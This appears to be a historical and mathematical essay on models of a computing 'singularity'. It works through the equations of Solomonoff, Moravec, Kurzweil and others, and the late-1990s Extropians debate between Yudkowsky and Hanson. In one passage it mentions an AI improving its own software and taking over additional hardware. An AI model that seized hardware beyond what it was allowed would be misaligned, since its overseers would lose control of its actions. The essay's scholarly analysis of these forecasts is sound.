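In Yudkowsky's scheme, the doubling time halves after every doubling, which goes far beyond the historical record in Moravec's own data. Moravec (1998) reports in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that computing power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. He labelled the curve "faster than exponential", and in his paper of the same year he described one way computers were helping to build their successors. Workstations had replaced chip designers' drafting boards, more and more design steps ran automatically, and the time to bring a new generation of computers to market had fallen from two years to less than nine months. But the doubling time stayed at two years for about fifteen doublings before it shortened at all, and it took some forty years to halve.

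The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had derived an infinity from a similar rule in 1985. Moravec published his own equations in 1999 and 2003, after Yudkowsky's essay.

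## Equations that reach infinity: Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's post, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote equations for a scientific community made up partly of machines and found that its size would become infinite at a definite date. Ray Solomonoff had trained as a physicist and worked mainly on getting machines to infer general rules from data. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called his work "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the Singularity. Some later equations also reach infinity, while others stay finite at every date, depending mostly on how much a given addition to knowledge is assumed to improve computers.

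In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers, who coined the term "speed explosion", credited Solomonoff with setting out the argument for one and called Yudkowsky's 1996 version "succinct". He gave no evidence that Yudkowsky had read Solomonoff's 1985 paper. Yudkowsky's designers think faster and faster, while Solomonoff's artificial researchers become more numerous, which Chalmers called a "population explosion". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord attributed the series of two years, one year and half a year to Solomonoff, but that series is Yudkowsky's. In Solomonoff's paper, the cost of computing halves every four years, and then every two years once the artificial researchers match the human ones.

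### A research community that buys its own growth

Solomonoff began his calculation at the point where machines with roughly human problem-solving ability have become cheap enough to buy in large numbers. He used four quantities:

- c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. It equals 1 at the start.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start.
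- R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, which stays constant. At R = 1, a year's money would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price.
- A is the rate at which a community of size 1 improves x. A halving of costs every four years gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 a year, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The first equation gives the rate at which the community grows, which is the money spent times the computing that each dollar buys:

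dc/dt = Rx

The second gives the growth rate of x as a proportion of x itself, like an interest rate:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

A community that stayed at size 1 would double x every four years, which is an ordinary Moore's law, while one twice as large would double it every two years.

To combine the equations, take the rate of change of both sides of the first one. The left side becomes d²c/dt², and the right side becomes R times the rate of change of x. By the second equation, x changes at the rate Acx. Since Rx is the same thing as dc/dt, the result is

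d²c/dt² = Ac × dc/dt

The right side is the rate of change of Ac²/2, so dc/dt must equal Ac²/2 plus a constant. At the start c is 1 and dc/dt is R, which makes the constant R − A/2. Therefore

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the community grows hyperbolically, at a rate proportional to the square of its size, and c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff published times of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for R = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Exact integration gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

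He considered R = 0.1 a realistic case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a brain cost ten million dollars, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of halving costs would bring that down to 100 million. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would buy a tenth of a human community in the first year. The equations then give this schedule:

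| Size of the community (c) | Years since the start | Time left until infinity | Computing per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 years | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.7 years | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 14 months | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 6 weeks | 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 4 days | 870,000 |

Solomonoff did not believe the equations would hold all the way to infinity. He wrote that when infinities like this occur in science, they usually indicate that the equations are losing their validity as the infinity approaches. He expected the community to grow to at least 100 times its original size within the eleven years, which was enough for his purposes. Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, likewise wrote that Solomonoff's "infinity point" would in practice yield only a finite, though significant, improvement.

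Even for c to reach 100, a dollar must buy 8,700 times as much computing as at the start. That is about thirteen doublings, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace. Including the thousandfold improvement over the forty years before the start, costs have to fall by almost seven powers of ten from their 1985 level. Solomonoff named the continued exponential fall in costs as the critical assumption. He noted that it had lasted so far only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see candidates for "several more orders of magnitude", but beyond that he had only faith in past performance.

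Suppose that a community of a given size adds a fixed amount to x each year, instead of a fixed percentage. The second equation then becomes dx/dt = Ac, so d²c/dt² = RAc and c grows exponentially. The machines still do research and make their successors cheaper, but their number is finite at every date. So a feedback loop alone does not produce an infinity. The research also has to keep producing percentage gains, however good the technology already is.

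After finishing the paper, Solomonoff thought he might have underestimated the price of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten. But he also thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much. Human scientists share ideas through speech, a very narrow channel, whereas the parts of one large machine would have quick and detailed access to each other. He therefore expected a machine n times as large to be much more than n times as productive, which would make growth steeper than his equations allow. He gave no measurement to support this expectation.

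### The 1996 argument as an equation

Yudkowsky's version needs only one quantity, the designers' speed s, which equals 1 at human equivalence. In subjective time it doubles every two years, a growth rate of k = (ln 2)/2, or about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. By the calendar it grows s times as fast:

ds/dt = ks × s = ks²

The solution is s = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite when t = 1/k. That is 2/ln 2 years, or about 2.9.

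The stepwise version takes four years to reach infinity because its designers keep the old machine until they finish each doubling. Continuous upgrading cuts the first doubling from two years to 1.44, and every later one by the same proportion.

The time to reach infinity depends on when the designers switch to faster machines. It is 7.4 years if they wait for a machine ten times as fast, and 3.0 years if they switch after every 10 percent gain. The four-year figure therefore depends partly on the assumption that they switch at each doubling. If the other premises stay the same, no upgrade policy can bring the time below about 2.9 years.

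Continuous equations also make it hard to see a requirement that is clear when growth happens in steps. Ord proved that stepwise growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite time and the gains add up to an infinite amount. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the quantity never becomes infinite, even if every step multiplies it by two raised to the power of its current size. If the nth step takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, the quantity does become infinite at a finite date, even if the nth step adds just 1/n.

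### How knowledge turns into speed

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, approached the matter through what computer designers know. He called the total "world knowledge", W, and let V stand for the speed and memory of computers. He assumed at first that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies V by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

where exp(W) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. To avoid constants, he chose units in which every growth rate starts at 1.

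In the past, a roughly constant number of people worked at a steady pace, so knowledge grew steadily: dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law. Next he supposed that computers create all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed: dW/dt = V. Since V grows at V times the rate of W, this gives

dV/dt = V²

which is the continuous form of the 1996 argument in different units. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative until the infinity at t = 0. One unit of time is how long an ordinary Moore's law takes to multiply speed by e, or 2.9 years if it doubles speed every two. Speed is 1 at t = −1, so infinity again comes 2.9 years later.

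In a third case, which Moravec considered the most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. When V is 1, computers contribute as much as all the people do. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which at first looks like an ordinary Moore's law but also reaches infinity at t = 0. With two-year doublings, V reaches infinity exactly two years after it reaches 1. This is sooner than 2.9 years because people are still doing part of the work.

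The transition would be hard to notice in the record because growth would at first look much like the old Moore's law. When computers contribute a hundredth as much as people, speed is growing only 1 percent faster than under that law, and infinity is about thirteen years away. When they contribute a tenth as much, speed is growing 10 percent faster, and infinity is less than seven years away.

Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions, whose effects multiply. A better algorithm may halve the computation a task needs, a better processor layout may get twice the computation from the same number of gates, and better circuit technology may fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together they make a computer eight times as good. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete or weakens its effect, and searching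 through a growing stock of knowledge may take more computing.

He therefore tried weaker relations between knowledge and speed. Speed still becomes infinite at a definite date if V grows only as exp(√W). The same happens with V = W², which he tried because the power of each computer and the number of computers might both grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power would grow as the square of knowledge. Growth became exponential only when he weakened the relation to V = W.

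If V = W^p and computers create all the knowledge, V grows at a rate proportional to V^(2 − 1/p). The table gives this exponent for four relations. The first is the limit as p becomes very large.

| How speed depends on knowledge | Exponent in the growth of speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | 2 | Infinite at a definite date |
| V = W² | 1.5 | Infinite at a definite date |
| V = W | 1 | Exponential |
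| V = √W | 0 | The same amount added every year |

### Any exponent above 1

Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these cases with a single family. He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, so that n = 1 gives an exponent of 2, n = 10 gives 1.1, and larger values of n bring it closer to 1. The equation

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

with x = 1 at the start has the solution

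x = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. Bringing the exponent closer to 1 postpones the infinity but never removes it. At exactly 1 the solution turns into e^t, an ordinary exponential, and the infinity disappears.

The next table converts Moravec's formula into years for a computer whose speed initially grows at a rate of one doubling every two years.

| Exponent | Years until infinity | Speed after 10 years | Speed after 20 years |
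|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | (past the infinity) | (past the infinity) |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | (past the infinity) | (past the infinity) |
| 1.1 | 29 | 70 | 135,000 |
| 1.01 | 289 | 34 | 1,300 |
| 1 | Never | 32 | 1,024 |

With an exponent of 1.01, twenty years of growth leave the computer only about 30 percent faster than an exponential would. A gap of that size could easily go undetected, because computing power is measured on different machines with different benchmarks. For decades, an exponent slightly above 1 gives nearly the same computers as an exponent of exactly 1, even though only the former makes computing power reach infinity in finite time.

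A narrow range of growth curves lies between the exponential and those that reach infinity in finite time. In 1999 Moravec guessed that growth in this range would be too rapid for any computer to calculate. By 2003 he had found ordinary formulas for some of these curves. If the growth rate is x(1 + log x), where log is again the natural logarithm, the solution is x = exp(e^t − 1). This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate increases exponentially, and it is finite at every date. When he squared the logarithm, x again reached infinity in finite time. Multiplying by further logarithms of logarithms gave triple and quadruple exponentials, which also stay finite at every date.

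Ord gives a general test for such equations. If a quantity A grows at the rate f(A), it takes a time of dA/f(A) to increase by a small amount dA. The total time is the sum of these times from the starting level to infinity. If that sum is finite, the quantity reaches infinity after that time, and otherwise it never does. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1 (in units where A first grows at a rate of 1), the total is 1. For f(A) = A or A log A, the total is infinite. The test requires the growth rate to stay positive at every level, since otherwise the quantity would stop growing at some point.

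An equation that never reaches infinity may still grow faster, over any period that matters, than one that does. From the same start as in the table, Moravec's double exponential multiplies speed by about 10^23 in eleven and a half years. The curve with an exponent of 1.1, which reaches infinity, multiplies it by 165 in the same time. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on how it behaves at arbitrarily large values, where any such equation is least trustworthy.

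### Very fast growth without an infinity

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used the same two quantities, V and W, in an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. This is the V = W case, in which Moravec's model no longer reached infinity in finite time.

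Kurzweil acknowledged that the first assumption was conservative, because innovations generally improve V "by a multiple, not in an additive way". He gave much the same examples as Moravec, including a circuit technology and a faster algorithm whose effects multiply. But he kept the additive equation. If he had made it multiplicative, he would have got V = exp(W), and V would have reached infinity in finite time.

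He then added N, the resources society devotes to computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially and independently. If knowledge grows in proportion to both V and N, knowledge grows as a double exponential. This matched his observation that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the time he wrote.

Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questioned why the resources should grow on a fixed schedule. New knowledge would presumably benefit the economy and population that supply them, and the equations would then have a finite-time singularity. This is true if resources grow as any positive power of knowledge, because the exponent in the growth of knowledge then rises above 1. If resources grew only with the logarithm of knowledge, knowledge would still grow as a double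 exponential. Kurzweil's result therefore requires this feedback to be absent or unusually weak.

He knew that other assumptions led to infinity. The appendix states that any growth rate of the form W^a, with a above 1, reaches infinity, and that "even the modest" W² is enough. He rejected such equations because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the data to date match a double exponential.

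Because matter is finite, we have good reason to disbelieve that computing power would reach infinity. But this is not a good reason to prefer a double exponential, which would also outgrow any fixed supply of matter and energy, within a few decades if it started at the pace of Moore's law. Both kinds of equation must fail at some point, and we can't tell from the existence of a limit which one describes the growth before it.

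The data, at least as Kurzweil summarised them, are less decisive than he suggested. In a double exponential, the doubling time falls by the same proportion in equal periods, so if it begins at three years and ends at one, it should be about 1.7 years halfway through. In growth with a constant exponent above 1, the doubling time falls by the same amount in equal periods, so the halfway value should be two years, as Kurzweil reported. An exponent of about 1.03 reproduces his doubling times of three, two and one years, and leads to infinity around the middle of the twenty-first century. Figures rounded to whole years can't establish either curve, but they don't rule out the kind he rejected.

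Kurzweil also offered a theoretical reason for the double exponential, based on the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thought this too high, since the internet does not become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. He supposed that its value to each user grows with the logarithm of n, which makes the total value proportional to n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives a growth rate of W + W ln W, the same equation that Moravec had solved in 2003. Metcalfe's rule would give a growth rate of W², which reaches infinity in finite time. The choice between the two rules depends on an analogy between knowledge and the users of a network, and Kurzweil offered no measurement of how well it holds.

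### The exponent and the knife-edge

Sandberg put many of these models into one form:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is knowledge or technology, g is a constant and φ is the exponent. X grows more slowly than an exponential if φ is below 1, grows exponentially if φ is 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date if φ is above 1. The result does not depend on computers. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, larger populations produce more inventions and inventions allow larger populations, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. Several weak effects can also add up to an exponent above 1. In an extension of that model, past inventions and accumulated capital together can produce an infinity when neither could do so alone.

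Some economists reject models that produce an infinity. Sandberg cites Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who required that knowledge neither become infinite in finite time nor start from zero at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both requirements. Sandberg replied that a simplified model can be useful without holding for all time. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them to mark where the theories stop applying. Solomonoff viewed his own equations the same way. On this view, such a model should be tested by how well it fits ordinary, finite growth.

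An exponent of exactly 1 looks like a coincidence. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) described a "knife-edge" as a result in which stable growth requires one particular value of a key parameter. He applied the idea to a different parameter, how strongly demand for computing responds to its price. If a given percentage fall in price produces a larger percentage rise in use, computing takes over a growing share of the economy. If it produces a smaller one, the share shrinks. Economic growth continues at its familiar rate of about 3 percent a year only at the boundary between these cases. But he warned that such reasoning is tricky, because there may be good reasons for a parameter to stay close to its special value.

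According to Ord, economists also apply the term to the exponent in growth equations. If nothing fixes the exponent at 1, steady exponential growth would seem very unlikely, and growth should either slow down or head for infinity. Ord objected that this assumes the growth rate is a power of the quantity. It might instead be A log A, for example if A counts artificial researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. Such growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity. Ord added that this case is itself narrow, and that a small loss from duplicated work could easily stop growth from following this formula.

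Moravec's first equation gives exponential growth because people work at a constant pace and faster computers do not speed them up. Without feedback from computing power to the speed of design, there is no exponent to measure, so the long, steady record of Moore's law does not imply an exponent of 1. The record is also compatible with an exponent of 2 once computers do the designing, as Yudkowsky supposed, or with one below 1.

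The exponent can also be calculated from the effort ratio, q. If only the designers' speed changes, it is 2 minus the base-2 logarithm of q. Yudkowsky's q of 1 gives an exponent of 2. At q = 2 the exponent is 1, and every doubling takes two calendar years because the designers' extra speed exactly offsets the extra work. If q is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last, as Hanson had suggested might happen with intelligence.

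## The dispute with Hanson and Yudkowsky's retreat

Hanson had asked for an argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years, which in the equations meant asking why q should be 1. Other subscribers to the Extropians list soon gave reasons to doubt that it should. Over the next five years Yudkowsky gave up the constant doubling time, but he came to expect an even more sudden Singularity.

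### Help that computers already gave

On the evening of November 17, 1996, William Kitchen, the subscriber who answered Hanson's point about smartness, also discussed the doubling time. In his reconstruction, the argument assumes that the minds designing computers so far have had fixed ability.

Kitchen thought the premise was false. Designers in 1996 already used languages for describing hardware in text, programs that route the wiring, simulators that test a circuit before it is built, and tools that predict how hot it will run. All of these get better as computers do. The number of designers had also grown considerably. The total intelligence working on computers had therefore been rising for decades, but the doubling time had stayed roughly the same. Kitchen expected intelligent machines to continue this pattern, with a doubling time that might be "shorter, but still constant", and with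 the usual lulls and bursts.

Kitchen's facts imply that q is above 1, but his conclusion depends on how far above. Suppose better tools and larger teams had together made designers 20 percent more productive with every doubling of computer power. A steady two-year pace would then mean that each doubling took 20 percent more work than the one before. If machines did that work and doubled their own speed each time, each doubling would take 60 percent as long as the last, and computing power would reach infinity after five years instead of four. Kitchen gave no figures, but his constant doubling time follows only if designers had become twice as productive with every doubling, which makes q equal to 2.

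Finney made the same observation two weeks later. He wrote that engineers were "already in the middle of a feedback loop", and that this was why progress was exponential. Moravec later derived the same exponential by assuming that people work at a steady pace with no help from computers. Both accounts fit the historical record, so it can't show what would happen once people are no longer needed. Engineers in 1996 thought no faster than engineers in 1960, however good their tools were, and this limited how quickly some of the work could be done. In Yudkowsky's scenario, that part of the work speeds up too.

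Eugene Leitl rejected the first of the four lines. Besides his claim that hardware was near saturation, he complained that processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory, and that the tricks designers used to hide this made machines unpredictable. He replied to the line about subjective years that his old home computer had started up in about a second and let him program at once, while his current one needed a lot of software before he could begin. He had taken "subjective" to mean how fast a computer seems to its user. This was an easy mistake to make, and two weeks later Kennita Watson told Yudkowsky that the term was a bad choice and needed a definition.

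Leitl's last point was that a mathematical singularity is not the same as the technological one, which he called a "mental, fuzzy picture" of a future too different to predict. Vinge used the word in this second sense, and Yudkowsky later did too.

### An attention-catcher

By the end of November, Yudkowsky was using the argument to win people over. On November 28 he posted a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in an interview with *Fortune* magazine. He gave the recipient the eighteen-month version under the heading "Quick Intro To The Singularity", and said that human history would end in less than thirty years. He then called the arguments "actually totally implausible", twelve days after he had first posted them.

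Two days later, *Extropian Form Letter* (Yudkowsky, 1996) proposed a standard outline that any member of the list could turn into an article or pamphlet. The outline was titled "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough", and the first of its fifteen points was that computers double in power every two subjective years. When Finney questioned the ideas, Yudkowsky said he wanted criticism only of the outline. Next to the point about doubling, he wrote, "The easiest argument to understand. Attention-catcher."

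He had put 2025 in the title to stress urgency. In the same reply, he told Finney that the changes could quite possibly come before the turn of the century. The figures he had given two days before could not produce a date that early under recursive Moore's law, so he must have based his expectations on something else.

Damien Sullivan, another member, remarked that the argument easiest to understand was also the easiest to doubt. Yudkowsky replied that this was not philosophy but "MEMETIC ENGINEERING". A meme is an idea that spreads from person to person. Yudkowsky explained that engineering a meme differs from selling because the designer works on the content as well as the presentation. Sullivan thought this would backfire because the people most worth reaching were the most likely to think about what they read, and they would trust the rest less if they found the extension of Moore's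 law silly.

### Hanson's two tests

Hanson returned to the argument in September 1998, during a debate he had organised. He had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. On September 17, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only participant willing to defend "explosive growth", by which he meant sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. He asked for Yudkowsky's best argument and for the earlier processes Yudkowsky would accept as comparisons, suggesting several, including the evolution of life, economic growth and past advances in computer hardware.

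Yudkowsky accepted none of them. He considered reasoning by analogy worthless, whichever side used it. He also wrote that "the argument from Moore's Law is specious" unless it comes from a computing researcher who can describe exactly how to reach a given level of performance. He was writing about extrapolation in general, but his own doubling argument extrapolates from Moore's law, and he had not described how to build the machines.

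The next day Hanson objected that a technical argument needs precise meanings for expressions such as "short time" and "rapidly". Hanson then posted the passage about doublings from "Staring into the Singularity" and tested it against history, on two readings of whose computing power sets the pace. (In several places he wrote "doubling time" where his reasoning requires the rate of improvement.)

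On the first reading, humanity and its machines together determine how fast hardware improves. But the human population grew enormously over a long period in which computer hardware did not improve. Hanson granted that the world's population had tripled since 1930 and that the pace of hardware improvement had kept up with it. He also saw no reason to count human brains in the total but not animal brains.

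On the second reading, only the people and machines that work on hardware count. Hanson believed that over the previous half century the pace had not risen in proportion to their number, though he had no figures and asked the list for some. He doubted that putting lots of people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much, or that doubling the number of researchers the following year would double the pace.

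All these cases involve more researchers, not faster ones. They count against the part of the essay in which Yudkowsky added up minds, but are weaker evidence against the part in which the minds speed up. If everyone in 1700 had lived, worked and run experiments a thousand times as fast, they would have built the computers of 1998 in under four months, because the same history would have happened faster. This assumes that physical processes speed up too, whereas in reality iron takes just as long to melt however fast people think. Still, a large number of people working at ordinary speed in 1700 would not show what faster minds could do.

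Hanson's half-century comparison is harder to answer. If a steady pace had required more and more researchers, each doubling was taking more work than the last, and the same would be true for machines.

Sullivan joined in the same afternoon, objecting to the essay's phrase "constant, unenhanced minds". He wrote that engineers use one chip to design a faster one, which then helps them design the next, and he doubted that anyone could build current chips in two years without their predecessors. He also thought it misleading to compare the world's computers with all human thought, because most human thought goes into seeing, hearing, talking and dealing with office politics. He thought it better to compare the thinking that an Intel engineer can commit to a design with the power of the chips the engineer is using. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but he saw no reason for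 growth to then become explosive instead of exponential.

### Too slow in some ways, too fast in others

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the passage as an introduction to the idea of runaway growth, not as a technical case for it. He conceded that recursive Moore's law "does not describe a plausible situation", because nothing justified continuing the eighteen-month doubling time forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of people and the same doubling time. He still called the projection pessimistic because of what it left out, and he defended it as a least-case argument.

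Hanson replied within two hours that his criticisms and Sullivan's suggested the scenario might be "greatly optimistic on other counts". He said Yudkowsky would have to answer them before anyone could accept the scenario as a lower bound on future growth.

Hanson was right about this. A least case works only if every error understates the speed of progress. Yudkowsky's omissions, such as nanotechnology, are errors of that kind, since including them would speed things up. But his first reason for calling the scenario implausible implies an error in the opposite direction. If the doubling time grows longer in subjective years, the schedule of two years, one year and six months is too fast. These errors might cancel out, or one might be much larger than the other, and nobody had estimated their sizes.

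Yudkowsky also appealed to positive feedback. He wrote that once technology can enhance intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how far it has already gone, and that anyone who studies feedback knows it drives things to "unreasonable" extremes. His examples were sexual selection and the marketing of competing standards. Feedback can do this, but money at compound interest also grows at a rate that depends on how much has accumulated, and it grows only exponentially. Runaway sexual selection also ends, as it did when peacocks' tails became absurdly long and then stopped growing.

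Yudkowsky's confidence came from his belief in his own skill as a programmer. He thought that, given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI of more than human scientific ability running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With substantially less computing power, he thought he would probably need ten years. "Because I, personally, think I can do it," he wrote. None of these forecasts follows from a doubling time.

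When Hanson pressed him for an analysis of timing, Yudkowsky refused to supply equations. He wrote that such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race, so extending them to superintelligence was absurd. He could have drawn a graph from past trends in computing and the runs of EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, but he said it would have been "a statistical lie". Fifteen years later he took a different view, proposing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) that each side state its assumptions about returns on investment as formal curves.

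Yudkowsky's refusal was partly reasonable, since an equation can make a guess look like a measurement. But "two years, one year, six months" is already an equation in words, and Hanson could test it only because it was that definite. Yudkowsky replaced it with something too vague to test. Another participant, Greg Burch, suggested that nobody understood intelligence well enough for the rigour Hanson wanted. Hanson disagreed because he thought there were plenty of reasonable ways to make the concept precise, and that perhaps the people with intuitions about a singularity had not tried them.

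### "A metaphor, not a projection"

In the 1996 post, Yudkowsky called infinite computing power a singularity in the mathematical sense, but by March 2000 he no longer did. In his letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal, he recounted how the word was first used for mathematical functions, then for black holes, then for the failure of prediction, and finally for infinities again. He concluded that it "really" means the rise of greater-than-human intelligence, which makes people's predictions break down. Leitl had told him much the same in 1996.

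Some readers still took the schedule literally. In *The Dazzle Effect*, Hixson (August 2001) reported that he had reread "Staring into the Singularity" and calculated that if computer speed was doubling every eighteen months in March 2001, and each doubling took half as long as the last, speed would become infinite in March 2004. This shocked him because he had expected nothing before 2005.

Yudkowsky replied that the passage was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it would apply only once AIs equal to human researchers were running on existing chips. He was right about the starting point, because in every version the series begins at human equivalence, and Hixson had begun it in the spring of 2001. But Hixson had good reason to read the passage as a projection, because Yudkowsky had called it "a fairly pessimistic projection" in the text that Hanson quoted in 1998.

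Hixson accepted the word "metaphor" but held that the process had already begun. He pointed out that computers were involved in nearly every phase of chip design, and argued that the effect would be hard to notice early in the curve. Kitchen, Finney and Sullivan had inferred ordinary exponential growth from computers' role in design, while Hixson inferred the beginning of something faster. Deciding between them would require knowing whether the doubling time shrinks as computers do more of the design. Hixson had the impression that it was shrinking, but admitted that he did not have enough data.

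By 2001, Yudkowsky had shortened his own estimate from the four years he gave in 1996 to a few weeks. He wrote that once human-equivalent AI existed, intelligence would probably begin to rise extremely steeply after "a couple of weeks, not a couple of years". The AI would improve its software and take over additional hardware, so it would not have to wait for engineers or machines to develop faster chips. Readers could check the 1996 figure by adding up a series, but he gave no schedule for the new one.

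Yudkowsky later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, including the essay, completely obsolete, and said that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law. This withdrawal is too broad to identify any particular mistake. The two reasons he gave Hanson in 1998 are more informative.

### Whether the later descriptions fit the 1996 post

Yudkowsky later described the argument as an illustration, which fits some of its early uses well. He wrote the "Quick Intro" and the form letter to catch attention, and he called the reasoning implausible within two weeks of posting it. The essay's stated purpose was to convey how incomprehensible such minds would be, which does not require infinite computing power. His later descriptions were therefore not simply excuses he made up after Hanson criticized the argument.

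They do not fit the post of November 16, in which Yudkowsky used the claim to refute Hanson's objection about rising difficulty. An illustration can't refute an objection. He also needed the infinity to be literal, because only unlimited thinking is enough for any task, "no matter *how* it scales up".

The later description does fit the post in one respect. "You don't need enhanced smartness" is already a least-case argument, because Yudkowsky grants for the sake of argument that machines may never think better than people and tries to reach his conclusion from speed alone. In 1996 he used the argument to claim that no difficulty could stop the process, but by 1998 he concluded from it only that the process would not keep to a human pace.

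Yudkowsky's retreat also left Hanson's original objection unanswered. When he admitted that the constant doubling time had no justification, he conceded that chips, like minds, might become harder and harder to improve. By 2001 he was relying on an AI's improvements to its own software, which is close to the case Hanson had asked about.

### What the least case still asserts

The claim without the infinity is that once technology can speed up the minds that do research, changes that would take people a million years or more could arrive within a few decades or less. This version does not need the doubling time to shrink. The table assumes, as before, that the first doubling takes two years, that the work requires only thinking, and that the machines move to faster hardware after each doubling.

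| Effort ratio (q) | Calendar time for each doubling | Time to live through a million subjective years | Time to live through a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long as the last | Under 4 years | Under 4 years |
| 2 | Always two years | 38 years | 58 years |
| 4 | Twice as long as the last | 2,300 years | 74,000 years |

The middle row has the steady exponential growth that Kitchen and Sullivan expected. Even if they are right that nothing becomes infinite, machines could still do a million years' worth of thinking within one human lifetime. The machines would have to become about 260,000 times faster than they were at human equivalence, which takes eighteen doublings.

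In the bottom row, the difficulty of each doubling grows faster than the machines' speed. The machines still end up much faster than people, but after sixty years they are only about sixteen times as fast as when they started. The least case therefore fails as a claim about the near future if q is well above 2.

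## Does each doubling take more research than the last?

Economists have since collected the kind of figures that Hanson asked the Extropians list for in 1998. The figures for chips support his suspicion that the effort ratio q is greater than 1, the value Yudkowsky assumed. But the measured rise in difficulty is far too slow to keep computing power finite.

### How the total depends on q

Suppose the first doubling takes the designers two subjective years, and every later one takes q times as much thinking as the last. The second doubling then takes 2q subjective years. The designers now run twice as fast, so it lasts q calendar years. The third takes 2q² subjective years at four times the original speed, or q²/2 calendar years. Each interval is q/2 times as long as the one before, and together they form a geometric series:

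2 + 2(q/2) + 2(q/2)² + ... = 4/(2 − q)

The formula holds as long as q is below 2. Yudkowsky's value, q = 1, gives his total of four years. If q is 1.5, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, each a quarter shorter than the last, and they add up to 8 years. At q = 2 the intervals stay at two years, and above 2 they lengthen, so in both cases computing power is finite at every date.

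The total time changes slowly when q is near 1 and very quickly when it is near 2. Raising q from 1 to 1.1 delays the infinity by about five months. At 1.9 the wait is 40 years, and at 1.99 it is 400. Showing that chips get harder to improve is therefore not enough to rule out the infinity, because the research needed for each doubling of speed would have to be at least twice that needed for the last.

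### An argument without figures

Members of the list discussed diminishing returns again in November 1999, after Moravec had put his equations online. Finney focused on the version where total computing power is the square of knowledge and people keep adding to knowledge at a steady pace. Knowledge then follows the tangent curve from trigonometry, which goes to infinity at a definite date. Finney thought it unlikely that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and he expected some effort to be wasted in coordinating more and more computers and people.

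Billy Brown, another subscriber, replied, "Not anytime soon." He thought making faster computers was more like making factories more efficient than like making aeroplanes faster, because engineers can choose among many ways around a physical obstacle. He saw no hard limit short of huge networks of molecular computers. On coordination, he argued that automation was already replacing slow dealings between people with much more efficient exchanges between programs.

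Neither of them said how strongly returns would diminish, and the outcome depends on that. In the version Finney criticised, computing power still reaches infinity if each doubling speeds up discovery by 50 percent instead of 100. The infinity disappears only if the gain is 41 percent or less. Moravec's conclusion could therefore hold even if Finney is right that returns diminish.

Hanson objected to the whole exercise. Anyone can write down equations, he argued, some with singularities and some without, but economists had spent fifty years finding out which ones fit actual growth. He offered a standard form:

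dY/dt = F₁^a₁ × F₂^a₂ × ...

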